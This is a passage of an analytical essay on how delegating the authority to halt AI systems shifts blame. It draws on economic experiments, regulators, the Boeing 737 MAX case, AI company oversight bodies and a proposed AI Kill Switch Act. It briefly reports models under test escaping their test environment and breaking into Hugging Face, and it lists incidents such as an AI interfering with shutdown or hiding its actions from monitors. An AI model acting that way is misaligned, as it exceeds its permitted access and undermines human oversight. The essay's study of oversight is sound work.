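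Afterwards, one randomly chosen recipient could give up a point to take away up to seven points from the other players. Recipients stated in advance what they would do in every possible situation, so the researchers also learned how they would react to choices that nobody in their group made.

Recipients deducted an average of 4.27 points from a dictator who chose the unfair split directly. When the dictator handed over the choice and the delegate picked the unfair split, recipients deducted only 1.31 points from the dictator and 3.96 from the delegate. The two players together lost about 5 points in both cases, so delegating shifted blame to the delegate without reducing the total.

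The dictators seem to have expected this. When recipients could not punish anyone, 17% of 35 dictators delegated, compared with 56% of 36 when they could. The samples were small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Delegating also had the highest expected payoff after deductions, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the equal split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. This was because 40% of delegates chose the unfair split and took most of the punishment for it.

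Dictators who delegated did not escape punishment entirely. Recipients took 1.31 points from them, compared with 0.75 from a delegate who had no say because the dictator had chosen the unfair split directly. Recipients probably took more from dictators who delegated because those dictators had passed up the chance to guarantee an equal split.

Bartling and Fischbacher also ran three variations. In one, the dictator could pass the choice to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. In another, the dictator could delegate or choose the equal split, but not the unfair one. In the third, participants played ten rounds in changing groups.

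| Version | Points lost by a dictator who chose the unfair split | Points lost by a dictator who handed over the choice, if the result was unfair | Points lost by a delegate who chose the unfair split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main experiment | 4.27 | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Choice can pass to a die | 4.64 | 2.98 | No delegate decides |
| Dictator cannot choose the unfair split | Not possible | 1.53 | 2.85 |
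| Ten rounds | 3.43 | 0.86 | 3.09 |

Letting a die decide cut the dictator's punishment by about a third, while letting another person decide cut it by more than two-thirds. An automatic trigger for halting an AI system might therefore protect its designers from blame less than an appointee would. However, a rule that responds to evidence of danger is easier to defend than a roll of a die.

In the ten-round version, which tested whether people eventually see through the tactic, recipients punished delegating dictators no more in later rounds than in earlier ones. Dictators also delegated more often over time, in 66% of cases in the last five rounds compared with 53% in the first five. An AI company makes release decisions repeatedly, so this result matters more for halts than a single-round result.

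### A measure of responsibility

To explain the pattern, Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people assign responsibility according to how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. Let *P* be the probability that an observer would have given the bad outcome before anyone acted, and *b* the probability once the delegate has the decision. If the delegate then brings about the bad outcome, its probability rises to 1. The total increase is 1 − *P*, and the shares are:

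- dictator: (*b* − *P*)/(1 − *P*)
- delegate: (1 − *b*)/(1 − *P*)

If *b* is lower than *P*, delegating made the bad outcome less likely, so the delegate bears all the responsibility. Chance never bears any responsibility, and nobody is responsible for a bad outcome that does not occur, however reckless they were.

Under this measure, responsibility for a missed halt depends partly on the delegate's reputation. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that a company will leave a dangerous model in use. The chief executive hands the decision to a panel, and the panel lets the model run. If outsiders had expected this panel to do so 40% of the time, the executive raised the probability by 10 of a possible 70 points and bears 14% of the responsibility. If they had expected it 90% of the time, the executive bears 86%. If the panel was strict and they had expected it only 20% of the time,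 the executive bears none.

But a strict panel makes an unnecessary halt more likely, so the executive who appointed it bears more of the responsibility if one happens. An executive should therefore appoint strict people if they mainly fear blame for missed halts, and lenient people if they mainly fear blame for unnecessary ones. The previous section gave reasons to expect that executives in AI companies mainly fear blame for unnecessary halts.

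The measure predicted punishment fairly well. On its own it accounted for 42% of the variation in deductions, compared with 21% for the fairness of the outcome, 29% for the unkindness of each player's intention, and 37% for those two combined. But it underestimated how much recipients would punish dictators who delegated to a person. Based on what a separate group of participants believed about how people play the game, these dictators bore about 2% of the responsibility for an unfair split, whereas recipients took about a quarter of the deductions from them.

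### Delegates who have no real choice

According to the measure, a delegate who cannot prevent the bad outcome bears no responsibility for it. Oexl and Grossman tested this in *Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary* with a game in which the intermediary could choose only between unfair splits, so a dictator who delegated made unfairness certain. Recipients still punished dictators less for delegating than for choosing an unfair split directly, and they punished the intermediary more. This happened only when the intermediary had some choice to make. An intermediary who could only start a random draw between the unfair splits attracted no extra punishment.

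All these games use deductions to measure blame, but participants may not think that an unequal split of someone else's money is wrong. To correct this weakness, Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, wrote scenarios in which a legislature delegates policy to an administrative agency, and asked participants how blameworthy each body was. Participants blamed the legislature significantly less when it acted through an agency than when it acted directly, even if the agency was effectively powerless to change the result.

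A company could put its safety committee in the same position. Suppose executives fix a launch date and let the committee choose only between two weak sets of safeguards for the model. The committee visibly makes a choice, but it cannot stop the launch. If the model then does serious harm, the experiments suggest that the executives would escape some of the blame even though they had ruled out a halt. Telling the public how little power the committee had might not fully correct this, since the recipients in Oexl and Grossman's game knew which splits were available to the intermediary.

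### Who ran the street repairs

Political scientists have looked for the same effect in public services. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, James, Jilke and colleagues showed 1,000 people in England photographs of badly damaged streets in a fictional town. They then gave each participant one of four descriptions of who ran street maintenance, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how much local politicians were to blame.

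Participants who were not told who managed the repairs gave an average blame score of 75.4. The average was 80.6 among those who read that politicians managed the repairs day to day, 76.4 among those who read that a unit inside the local government did, and 77.9 among those who read that a private company did. Compared with direct management by politicians, the internal unit lowered blame by a statistically significant 4.2 points. The private company lowered it by 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. James and colleagues concluded that politicians could reduce blame by delegating to public managers but not by contracting out. They suggested that many people in England distrust private firms in public services and blame politicians for hiring them.

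*A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”* (Walker, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, adding Hong Kong and South Korea to the original Western setting. This time, contracting out reduced blame. The effects of delegation were typically weaker in East Asia, as the researchers had expected because of cultural differences.

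The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The first study's 95% confidence interval for the private company runs from a reduction of about 6.3 points to an increase of about 0.9, which includes the 4.2-point reduction for the internal unit. James and colleagues note that the two reductions did not differ significantly. With 250 people per description, they could not tell whether a contractor protects politicians less than an internal unit does. The replication was more than three times as large, so it was more likely to detect a modest effect. Attitudes to contractors may also vary by time and place, but the results could differ even if they don't.

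Whichever study is right about contractors, the first found small effects. Politicians got at least as much blame under either form of delegation as they did from people who knew nothing about how the town organised repairs. Delegating only spared them the extra blame that came from running the service themselves. By the same logic, a chief executive who announces that they personally approve every release will probably get more blame after a disaster than one who doesn't say who approves releases.

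The results probably differ from those of the Zurich game because the politicians still funded the service and chose its manager. Participants learned this, so they could blame the politicians for a small budget or a poor choice of manager. An AI company's executives also appoint the safety staff and decide how many engineers and how much computing power those staff get.

### Bank supervision as the closest case

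Bank supervision resembles AI safety oversight more than street repair does, because specialists try to prevent rare and very expensive failures, and most people can judge their work only after something has gone wrong. After the European banking crisis, governments gave an EU authority supervision of the largest banks. *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany* (Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this would protect a national government from blame when a bank failed.

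The study used a conjoint experiment, in which participants compare profiles whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate each feature's effect separately. The 1,724 participants, all living in Germany, saw pairs of fictional political parties. The profiles included whether the party was in government, whether the national or the EU authority had more power over banks, and how much of a bank bailout taxpayers had paid for.

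Governing parties lost support when they funded bailouts with taxpayers' money, and EU supervision did not reduce the loss. The researchers conclude that delegating made the loss larger, but the estimated difference was slight and not statistically significant in their main analysis. The safer conclusion is that delegating did not shift the blame. The researchers put the loss at 12% to 18%, which is probably too high because the figures appear to be coefficients from a probit model (a statistical model of yes-or-no choices), not percentages. The corresponding drop in the probability of support would be at most about 5 to 7 percentage points.

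Delegation seemed to backfire for governing parties that opposed European integration. They lost more support after a bailout if the EU had been in charge of it, perhaps because voters saw them as having given power to an institution they claimed to distrust. The researchers tested many subgroups, so some of the differences they found may be due to chance.

Two features of the experiment make it a weak test of delegation. First, bailouts reduced support for opposition parties at least as much as for governing parties. Participants may have been angry at politicians in general, in which case the government had little blame to shift. Second, Germany's national bank regulator, BaFin, is already formally independent of the government. Moving supervision to the EU therefore replaces one independent body with another, although only about a quarter of participants knew that BaFin was independent.

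The second problem would also arise with AI. If a European government's national regulator already handled AI safety, the AI Office's power to withdraw a model might do little to protect that government from blame, because the government could have blamed its regulator anyway.

### Sending someone else to announce the decision

A leader may prefer to keep the decision and let someone else deliver the bad news. Garofalo and Rott (2018), in *Shifting Blame?*, adapted the Zurich game to study this. The dictator always chose the split, but in some versions a spokesperson told the recipients about it. Whoever announced an unfair split had to pick one of two prepared messages. One expressed regret, and the other said that the dictator needed the money and that the recipients would have done the same.

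When recipients could punish the two players separately, 45% paid to do so after the dictator announced an unfair split, compared with 66% after a spokesperson announced it. They took more from the dictator than from the spokesperson, an average of €1.58 compared with €1.14, so the spokesperson did little to protect the dictator.

The messages seem to explain the increase. Spokespersons mostly expressed regret, while dictators mostly pleaded need. Recipients punished 70% of the time after a message of regret and 44% after a plea of need. When Garofalo and Rott compared identical messages, who delivered them made no significant difference. Some of these comparisons use very small samples, however. Only eight recipients received a message of regret directly from a dictator in the versions that allowed separate punishment.

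The researchers think that recipients took regret as an attempt to shift blame. In another version, where recipients had to deduct the same amount from both players, neither the messenger nor the message mattered much. If the researchers are right, an executive who orders an unpopular halt and sends the head of safety to apologise for it could make matters worse. But regret is hard to believe from people who have just given themselves 9 points out of 20. A company that withdraws a profitable model usually loses money, so customers might find its regret more believable.

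### Whether credit moves too

Machiavelli also advised keeping popular decisions in one's own hands. Argenton, Potters and Yang tested this advice in *Receiving Credit* (2022) by letting recipients hand out reward points instead of punishment. The participants were US students who played online. Recipients gave an average of 3.24 points to a dictator who chose the equal split directly and 2.13 to one who delegated to someone who then chose it. The delegate received 3.16.

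This looks like a smaller shift than the one for blame, but giving rewards was free for recipients, and they gave some points to almost everyone. Argenton and colleagues suggest using 1.91 points, the average for a delegate who had made no decision, as a baseline. Above that baseline, a dictator earned 1.33 points for choosing the equal split directly and 0.22 for delegating, a loss of more than 80%. By this measure, credit shifts at least as completely as blame. The researchers chose the baseline after seeing the results, so the figure is rough. A separate version of their experiment with punishment reproduced the pattern from Zurich.

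Credit had much less influence on whether dictators delegated. The share who did was 10% without rewards and 16% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The leader of an AI company has even less credit to lose by delegating, since a halt that prevents a disaster seldom earns much.

### From a split of 20 points to a halt

The Zurich result does not imply that delegating makes halts rarer, though it is often a reason to worry about delegation. The delegate in that experiment lost 3.96 points, 93% of what a dictator lost for the same choice. If an appointee who takes over halt authority also takes on 93% of the blame for each kind of mistake, then in the earlier example of diluted blame, *F* falls from 1 to 0.93 and *M* from 0.95 to 0.88. The appointee still halts only when the chance of danger is above 51%.

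The threshold for halting changes if whoever takes over the decision faces a different balance of blame for missed and unnecessary halts. An outside scientist with a reputation for preventing accidents may fear a missed halt more than the executives do. A safety manager whose bonus and promotion depend on the product team may fear an unnecessary halt more. The delegates in the Zurich game resembled the manager because they earned 9 points from the unfair split, as the dictators did. An official at the EU's AI Office gains nothing from a launch, so they might choose differently from those delegates.

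Delegation is also more tempting for someone with halt authority than it was for the dictators, because no choice about a possibly dangerous AI system is as safe from blame as the equal split was. Dictators who chose the equal split avoided nearly all punishment, losing 0.19 points on average.

None of these experiments involved AI systems or deaths. Participants judged unfair splits, fictional policies, damaged streets and bank bailouts. If the harm were much greater, people might blame whoever was at the top despite the delegation. The German voters' response to bank bailouts is consistent with that, but the effects were also small for street repair, so the size of the harm cannot be the whole explanation.

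The laboratory results also depend on recipients knowing who made the choice. A formal transfer of halt authority to a named person gives the public someone else to blame. An informal government request, like the one that limited GPT-5.6, may leave people unsure whom to blame. Total blame could then shrink, which did not happen in Zurich.

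## Giving the power to halt to an arm's-length body

Handing halt authority to someone else changes the number of halts only if the new holder faces different pressures from the old one. An arm's-length body may do so. How separate it really is from the people who set it up depends on four features:

- who appoints and removes its members
- who pays for it
- who supplies its information
- who can override it

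A body can be independent in some respects but not others. Members of a safety panel can vote as they like if no executive can dismiss them, but they still depend on the company if they see only the test results it sends them. A panel without its own budget can't hire engineers to check those results. And if the chief executive can reverse the panel's decisions, its members may anger the company's customers by ordering a halt that lasts only an afternoon.

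### Why governments gave interest rates to central banks

The best-known argument for arm's-length bodies comes from monetary policy. Lower interest rates create jobs fairly soon, while the inflation they cause arrives later, perhaps after an election. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why a government that can revise its policy at any time gets a bad result even if it means well. Businesses and workers expect it to cut rates, so they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does and letting that person set policy without interference.

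The US Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker is the standard example. It pushed short-term interest rates to about 20% in 1981. Unemployment reached 10.8% late in 1982, and builders mailed Volcker pieces of lumber in protest. Inflation fell from 13.5% in 1980 to 3.2% in 1983. All four features favoured the Federal Reserve. Its governors had 14-year terms, and the president could remove them only for cause. It funded itself with the interest from its own assets and employed its own economists, and overriding it would have taken an act of Congress.

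Halts have the same timing problem, since customers lose the system at once and the benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen. By Rogoff's logic, a company or government should give the power to halt to people who fear a missed halt more than it does, because they will act when the chance of danger is lower.

The comparison with central banks is weakest on feedback. The public can eventually see from monthly inflation figures that an unpopular central bank was right, but nobody can count the disasters that halts have prevented.

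Economists also disagree about whether central bank independence itself lowers inflation. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no clear loss of growth. Adam Posen argued that a strong financial sector, which dislikes inflation, may explain both the independence and the low inflation. If he is right, a central bank can resist angry builders partly because the financial sector supports it. An AI regulator would have fewer powerful allies, since the richest companies in its field are the ones it might have to stop.

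### Agencies as a place to put blame

In a 1977 book on Congress and a 1982 article on regulation, the political scientist Morris Fiorina gave a less flattering account of why legislators create agencies. Members of Congress pass a law with a popular aim and vague terms, take credit for it, and leave an agency to decide who bears the costs. When the agency's decisions anger people, members criticise it and earn more gratitude by helping individual constituents deal with the agency.

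A little algebra shows when this pays. Suppose legislators who make a decision themselves get credit *B* and blame *C*. If an agency makes it, they keep a fraction *b* of the credit and *c* of the blame. Legislators gain by delegating when the blame they avoid exceeds the credit they lose:

(1 − *c*) × *C* > (1 − *b*) × *B*

Halts easily meet this condition because they earn so little credit. If a halt brings 10 units of blame and 1 of credit, and legislators lose 80% of the credit by delegating, they gain as long as they shed more than 8% of the blame. Dictators in the Zurich game shed about 70%, but politicians in the English survey on street repair shed only about 5%, which would not be enough.

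Legislators with this motive have no reason to make the agency strong. If it depends on them for its budget and its head fears their hearings, it will struggle to resist when a member of Congress calls on behalf of a company. The agency takes the blame for each halt it orders and gets no support, so it probably orders fewer. This doesn't hurt the legislators until a disaster happens, and then they can blame the agency for that too.

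Both accounts begin with the same separation of powers. A government would give the body secure terms of office, its own money and information, and protection from override if it wanted the body to be effective, but not if it only wanted a shield from blame.

### Regulators who fear complaints

Members of an arm's-length body also have their own reputations to protect. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, a study of US electricity regulators, the economist Clare Leaver (2007) assumes that regulators want to serve the public but also want their peers and future employers to think them competent.

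In her model, a regulator decides whether to be tough on a utility, for instance by starting a review that would cut its prices. Being tough is right if the firm's costs have fallen and a mistake if they have risen. The firm knows its costs exactly, but the regulator has an imperfect estimate, which is better the more able the regulator is. The firm threatens to publicise any tough decision that turns out to be a mistake, and keeps quiet about lenient mistakes because it profits from them.

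Some invented numbers show how this distorts decisions. Suppose able regulators are right 90% of the time and less able ones 60%, and employers think a given regulator is equally likely to be either. If all regulators act on their estimates, employers draw these conclusions:

| What employers see | Chance that the regulator is able |
| --- | --- |
| Tough decision, no complaint from the firm | 60% |
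| Tough decision, which the firm shows to be a mistake | 20% |
| Lenient decision | 50% |

An able regulator who estimates that costs have fallen can expect a rating of 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56% from being tough, compared with 50% from being lenient. A less able one can expect only 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44% from being tough. Unless their wish to do the job well outweighs the damage to their reputation, less able regulators are therefore better off being lenient, even though toughness is more likely to be right. They won't all be lenient all the time, because employers would then take any tough decision as proof of ability, and less able regulators would start to imitate it. But there is still too much leniency overall, and it grows as reputation matters more.

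Leaver contrasts this with the theory of capture, in which firms in effect buy favourable decisions. Reformers who worry about capture often recommend short terms because they think a firm gains more from corrupting an official who will stay for years. Leaver's model points towards longer terms, because they make regulators less anxious about their next job.

Leaver tested the two theories on state utility commissions and the private electricity companies they regulated. When costs fall, a commission that protects customers should review prices. The capture theory predicts that longer terms for commissioners make such reviews rarer, while Leaver's model predicts that they make them more common. The data fitted her model. When terms were six years rather than five, the yearly chance of a review was about 6 percentage points higher on average. It was about 12 points higher for companies with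 the lowest operating expenses and no different for those with the highest.

Household prices were also 0.0666 cents per kilowatt-hour lower for each extra year of term. Leaver estimates that this saves each household around $20 a year, but that is probably too high. The estimate assumes that a household uses 105 million BTU of electricity, or about 31,000 kilowatt-hours, which looks like the figure for all household energy. At a more typical 10,000 kilowatt-hours, the saving is about $7.

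The study compares states that differ in many ways. Leaver's statistical methods allow for this but can't remove all doubt. The study is also about prices, where a mistake can lose people money but not their lives. Still, the mechanism closely fits decisions to halt AI systems. An AI company knows more about its model than any regulator, and it has every reason to publicise an unnecessary halt and none to reveal that a regulator let a dangerous model through.

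If Leaver is right, members of a body with halt authority should serve long, non-renewable terms. Six or eight years might work, although her evidence does not identify a best length. It would also help to recruit people who are near the end of their careers or have a secure post to return to, since she advises against relying on mid-career professionals. That advice is hard to follow in AI, where many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the leading companies or hope to. Long terms would also keep a bad appointee in office longer.

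Another possible remedy, based on the model, is to make lenient mistakes as visible as tough ones. If independent testers could examine an AI system after its release and publish what the regulator had missed, leniency would no longer be a safe choice for an unsure regulator.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2019 aviation regulators around the world had to decide whether to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after two similar crashes. A Lion Air flight had crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

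| Date | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| 11 March | China becomes the first country whose regulator grounds the aircraft; Indonesia follows. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says it is still airworthy |
| 12 March | Britain and the EU ground it. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, says there is no basis for doing so |
| 13 March | Canada grounds it. A few hours later President Trump announces that the United States will too, and the FAA issues the order |

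It is hard to say which account of arm's-length bodies this case supports. The FAA could claim that it behaved like a good central bank. It resisted public alarm until satellite data and material from the crash site suggested that the two flights had gone wrong in a similar way, and then it changed its position. Foreign regulators had acted with less information. Once the first few had acted, the others also risked less blame by joining them, as did governments that suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine after others had done so.

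But this time the regulators who moved early were right. A faulty sensor could cause the aircraft's flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the FAA did not let the MAX fly again until November 2020. The FAA had strong evidence of the danger by December 2018, when its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had warned pilots after the first crash but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The harmful failure was not grounding the aircraft in the months before the Ethiopian crash, since the two-day delay after it led to no further accident.

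The FAA was weak on every feature except, perhaps, money. By law its administrator serves a five-year term, but the post had been vacant since January 2018, and Elwell was filling in without a fixed term. The president could replace him at any time. Much of the agency's information came from Boeing, whose employees did part of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

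Boeing could also appeal directly to the president, and its chief executive telephoned Trump on 12 March to vouch for the aircraft. China's regulator had no domestic manufacturer of the MAX to placate, and the country's trade dispute with the United States may also have made it easier to ground the aircraft. In this case, a regulator's independence from the manufacturer seems to have mattered more than its independence from politicians.

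Trump's announcement doesn't easily fit a simple reading of Fiorina. A president who wanted to avoid blame could have left the grounding to Elwell. But by the afternoon of 13 March, the United States was almost alone in letting the MAX fly, so grounding it had become the popular choice, and Trump announced it himself. An arm's-length body may be held responsible for its unpopular halts while its superiors announce the popular ones.

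### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

The leading AI companies have set up bodies meant to have some independence from their executives. These bodies differ from one another and from a government department under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Homeland Security under the proposed Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
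| Appointment | Board of the OpenAI nonprofit | The trustees elect their successors | The president, with the Senate's consent; the president can also dismiss |
| Money | OpenAI's business must supply staff and resources | Trustees may have no financial stake in Anthropic | Congress |
| Information | Mostly the company | Mostly the company | Company reports, subpoenas and inspections |
| Override | Presumably the nonprofit's full board | A large enough majority of shareholders can change its terms | The president in practice; the courts |

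The attorneys general of California and Delaware gave OpenAI's committee its present form. In 2025 they allowed OpenAI to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, controlled by the original nonprofit. In return they secured 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain has checked one by one. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require measures against risk, up to halting a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board but may observe its meetings.

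The committee does use its power. Kolter testified in court in May 2026 that it had formally asked for two releases to be delayed, that its requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. This is better evidence of the committee's power than a charter, but outsiders can't tell whether the delays were much of a burden on the company without knowing how long they were. Asking for more data also lets the committee delay a release without a formal refusal that anyone could later call a mistake.

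The committee's appointments and resources are less reassuring. By September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had not yet named a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, which it had until late October to do. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had staff of their own, though OpenAI may have provided help without announcing it. OpenAI has also not published the contract that sets out what the committee can approve.

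The most serious weakness may be a lack of information. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server and resumed cyber tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. A body that meets to review finished models may not hear about a dangerous test until it is over, and it is unclear whether its express power to halt releases would let it stop a test.

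Anthropic's trust is further removed from the business but has less direct control over any particular halt. Under the arrangement the company announced in 2023, trustees were to serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, and the company had to notify them before certain actions that could change it significantly. To stop a model, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they elect, and the directors would then have to instruct the executives. That process could work against a company that had become reckless over several years, but it is far too slow to stop a launch planned for next week.

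This arrangement is closer to Rogoff's idea than to a regulator. The trustees pick people who fear missed halts, and those people make the decisions. The trustees also stay out of sight, since customers angry about a withdrawn model would complain to Anthropic's chief executive instead. Given Leaver's results, the trustees' one-year terms look bad. But fellow trustees decide on renewal, not the company, so a trustee who wants to stay has no obvious need to please Anthropic, though one who hopes to work in AI afterwards might.

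### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would give a US government department an express power to shut down AI systems. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems, cut off users and shut the systems down. Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it.

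Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage. The Secretary may order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown, after determining that such an incident has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

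The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. These rules are much clearer than those behind the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

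The bill does not put appointments at arm's length from the president. The Secretary serves at the president's pleasure and would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, whom the president also appoints. A company could call the White House, as Boeing did in 2019, and reach the person who decides. The bill does better on information, because the department could demand documents, take testimony under oath and investigate for itself.

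The bill's reporting rules would probably make halts less likely. After ordering a halt, the Secretary must send Congress a report on the incident, the reasons and the company concerned, but no report is required when the Secretary learns of an incident and does nothing. Non-public information submitted by companies is also exempt from freedom-of-information laws. Critics would therefore have a report to use against a Secretary who orders a halt, but there may be no public record of a decision not to order one. Requiring the Secretary to report on every covered incident, with reasons for acting or not acting, would remove much of this difference.

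Complaints about a shutdown would also come quickly. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a sudden order could disrupt businesses that rely on an AI system and have no substitute ready. But the bill directs the department to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version, which a cautious Secretary might be more willing to order.

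The power would also come late and have gaps. The Secretary can act only after an incident, and incidents during structured testing do not count. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, that the company offers to others, and that brought in at least $500 million in the previous year. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the breach at Hugging Face, which helped to prompt the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could reply that the testing exclusion does not apply, because the bill defines adversarial testing as taking place in a controlled environment and the models had left theirs.

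In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. A rival Senate bill by the Republican John Kennedy would require a kill switch but let the company decide when to use it, so the government would order no halts and could take little of the blame for them. Kennedy tried to fast-track his bill on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead.

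### Why AI companies endorsed outside limits

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to develop better AI. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The statement does not call for a slowdown now or propose who should be able to order one.

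The signatories explain this by competition, saying that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would gain from cooperating. Suppose two companies each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each company is better off racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. A limit that binds them both would give each 3. According to experts cited in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), this is why companies want neutral, government-backed rules with a way to verify that everyone complies.

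Executives may also endorse government limits to avoid blame, although few would admit it. If the government orders a slowdown, a chief executive can tell investors and customers that the company had no choice. If the government does nothing and a disaster follows, the company can say that it asked for limits. The company also gives up little by endorsing limits as long as nobody imposes them.

The explanations imply that a company should want different kinds of body. To stop a race, a body must be able to halt every competitor. But a company that only wants to deflect blame could use a body that examines models and cannot stop them, since people in the delegation experiments blamed even nearly powerless intermediaries.

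The companies' detailed proposals support different explanations. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the federal framework that OpenAI published in June. Under that framework, a government centre would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them, and a company could release its model if the centre missed its deadline. The centre would also develop its methods with the companies it evaluates. Such a body would do little to restrain a rival, but it would give a company an official evaluation to cite after a disaster. Anthropic's proposal fits the competition explanation much better because its regime, modelled on the FAA, would let the government block or reverse a deployment.

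OpenAI's framework would keep companies liable for severe harms, without a blanket exemption for those that follow the rules. A company intent only on avoiding blame would leave this out, although Khan notes that the framework states it only as a principle. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that, in a separate post that month, OpenAI also called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

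The New York legislator Alex Bores offers a harsher test, which is how the labs lobby. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and elsewhere. Those efforts look bad beside a call for outside limits, but they are less clearly hypocritical if OpenAI wants a single national rule, since its federal framework includes annual independent audits and would override state laws.

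OpenAI's conduct in August weakens the claim that no company can slow down alone. Three weeks after the statement, it paused some work on its upcoming model, Astra, while Anthropic maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* stresses that neither company was stopping. Competition evidently limits how long a company will pause by itself, but it does not rule out pausing. Blame avoidance could explain the timing, since the Hugging Face breach had made inaction harder to defend, but so could alarm about the model.

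The wish to avoid blame doesn't explain most of the individual signatures well. An engineer who can't halt a system has little blame to pass on. Executives who sign put on record that they knew of a serious danger, which would count against them if they later let a dangerous system run. Someone who cared only about blame might have preferred to say nothing. Fear of an uncontrolled race seems a more likely motive for the employees. The companies probably had both motives, and the wish to avoid blame is easiest to see in a proposal for an evaluator that can't stop a release.

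A company that sincerely wants outside limits still needs someone willing to impose them. Some signatories were also wary of the government. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control*. In September, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". As long as the government refuses to make the decision, it stays with the executives, who can now say they tried to give it away.

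## The appointee who takes the blame

A chief executive who keeps the power to halt can still arrange for someone else to answer for how the company uses it. That person may be one of four types, which are easy to confuse because they can all hold the same job.

| Figure | When the role begins | Power over the decision | After a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scapegoat | After the harm, when superiors or critics look for a culprit | Possibly none | Takes blame that belongs largely to others |
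| Lightning rod | While in office, as criticism gathers | Often considerable | Usually stays and absorbs criticism that would otherwise reach the leader |
| Sacrificial appointee | Before the harm, on appointment | Often little | Superiors dismiss them to protect themselves |
| Accountable officer | Before the harm, on appointment | Enough to stop the system, with staff and information | Answers for their own decisions |

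The best way to tell whether a company has appointed an accountable officer or someone to take the blame is to see what happens when the appointee refuses to approve a launch. If the launch goes ahead anyway, or the company soon brings in a successor who approves it, the appointee was there to take the blame.

### Lightning rods in the White House

The political scientist Pendleton Herring argued around 1940 that US presidents should not bear all the grievances from minor defeats. If lesser officials answered for particular policies, the president would keep enough authority to lead. Richard Ellis built on this argument in a 1994 book about officials who "take the heat" for presidents. H. R. Haldeman, Richard Nixon's chief of staff, reportedly boasted of doing this.

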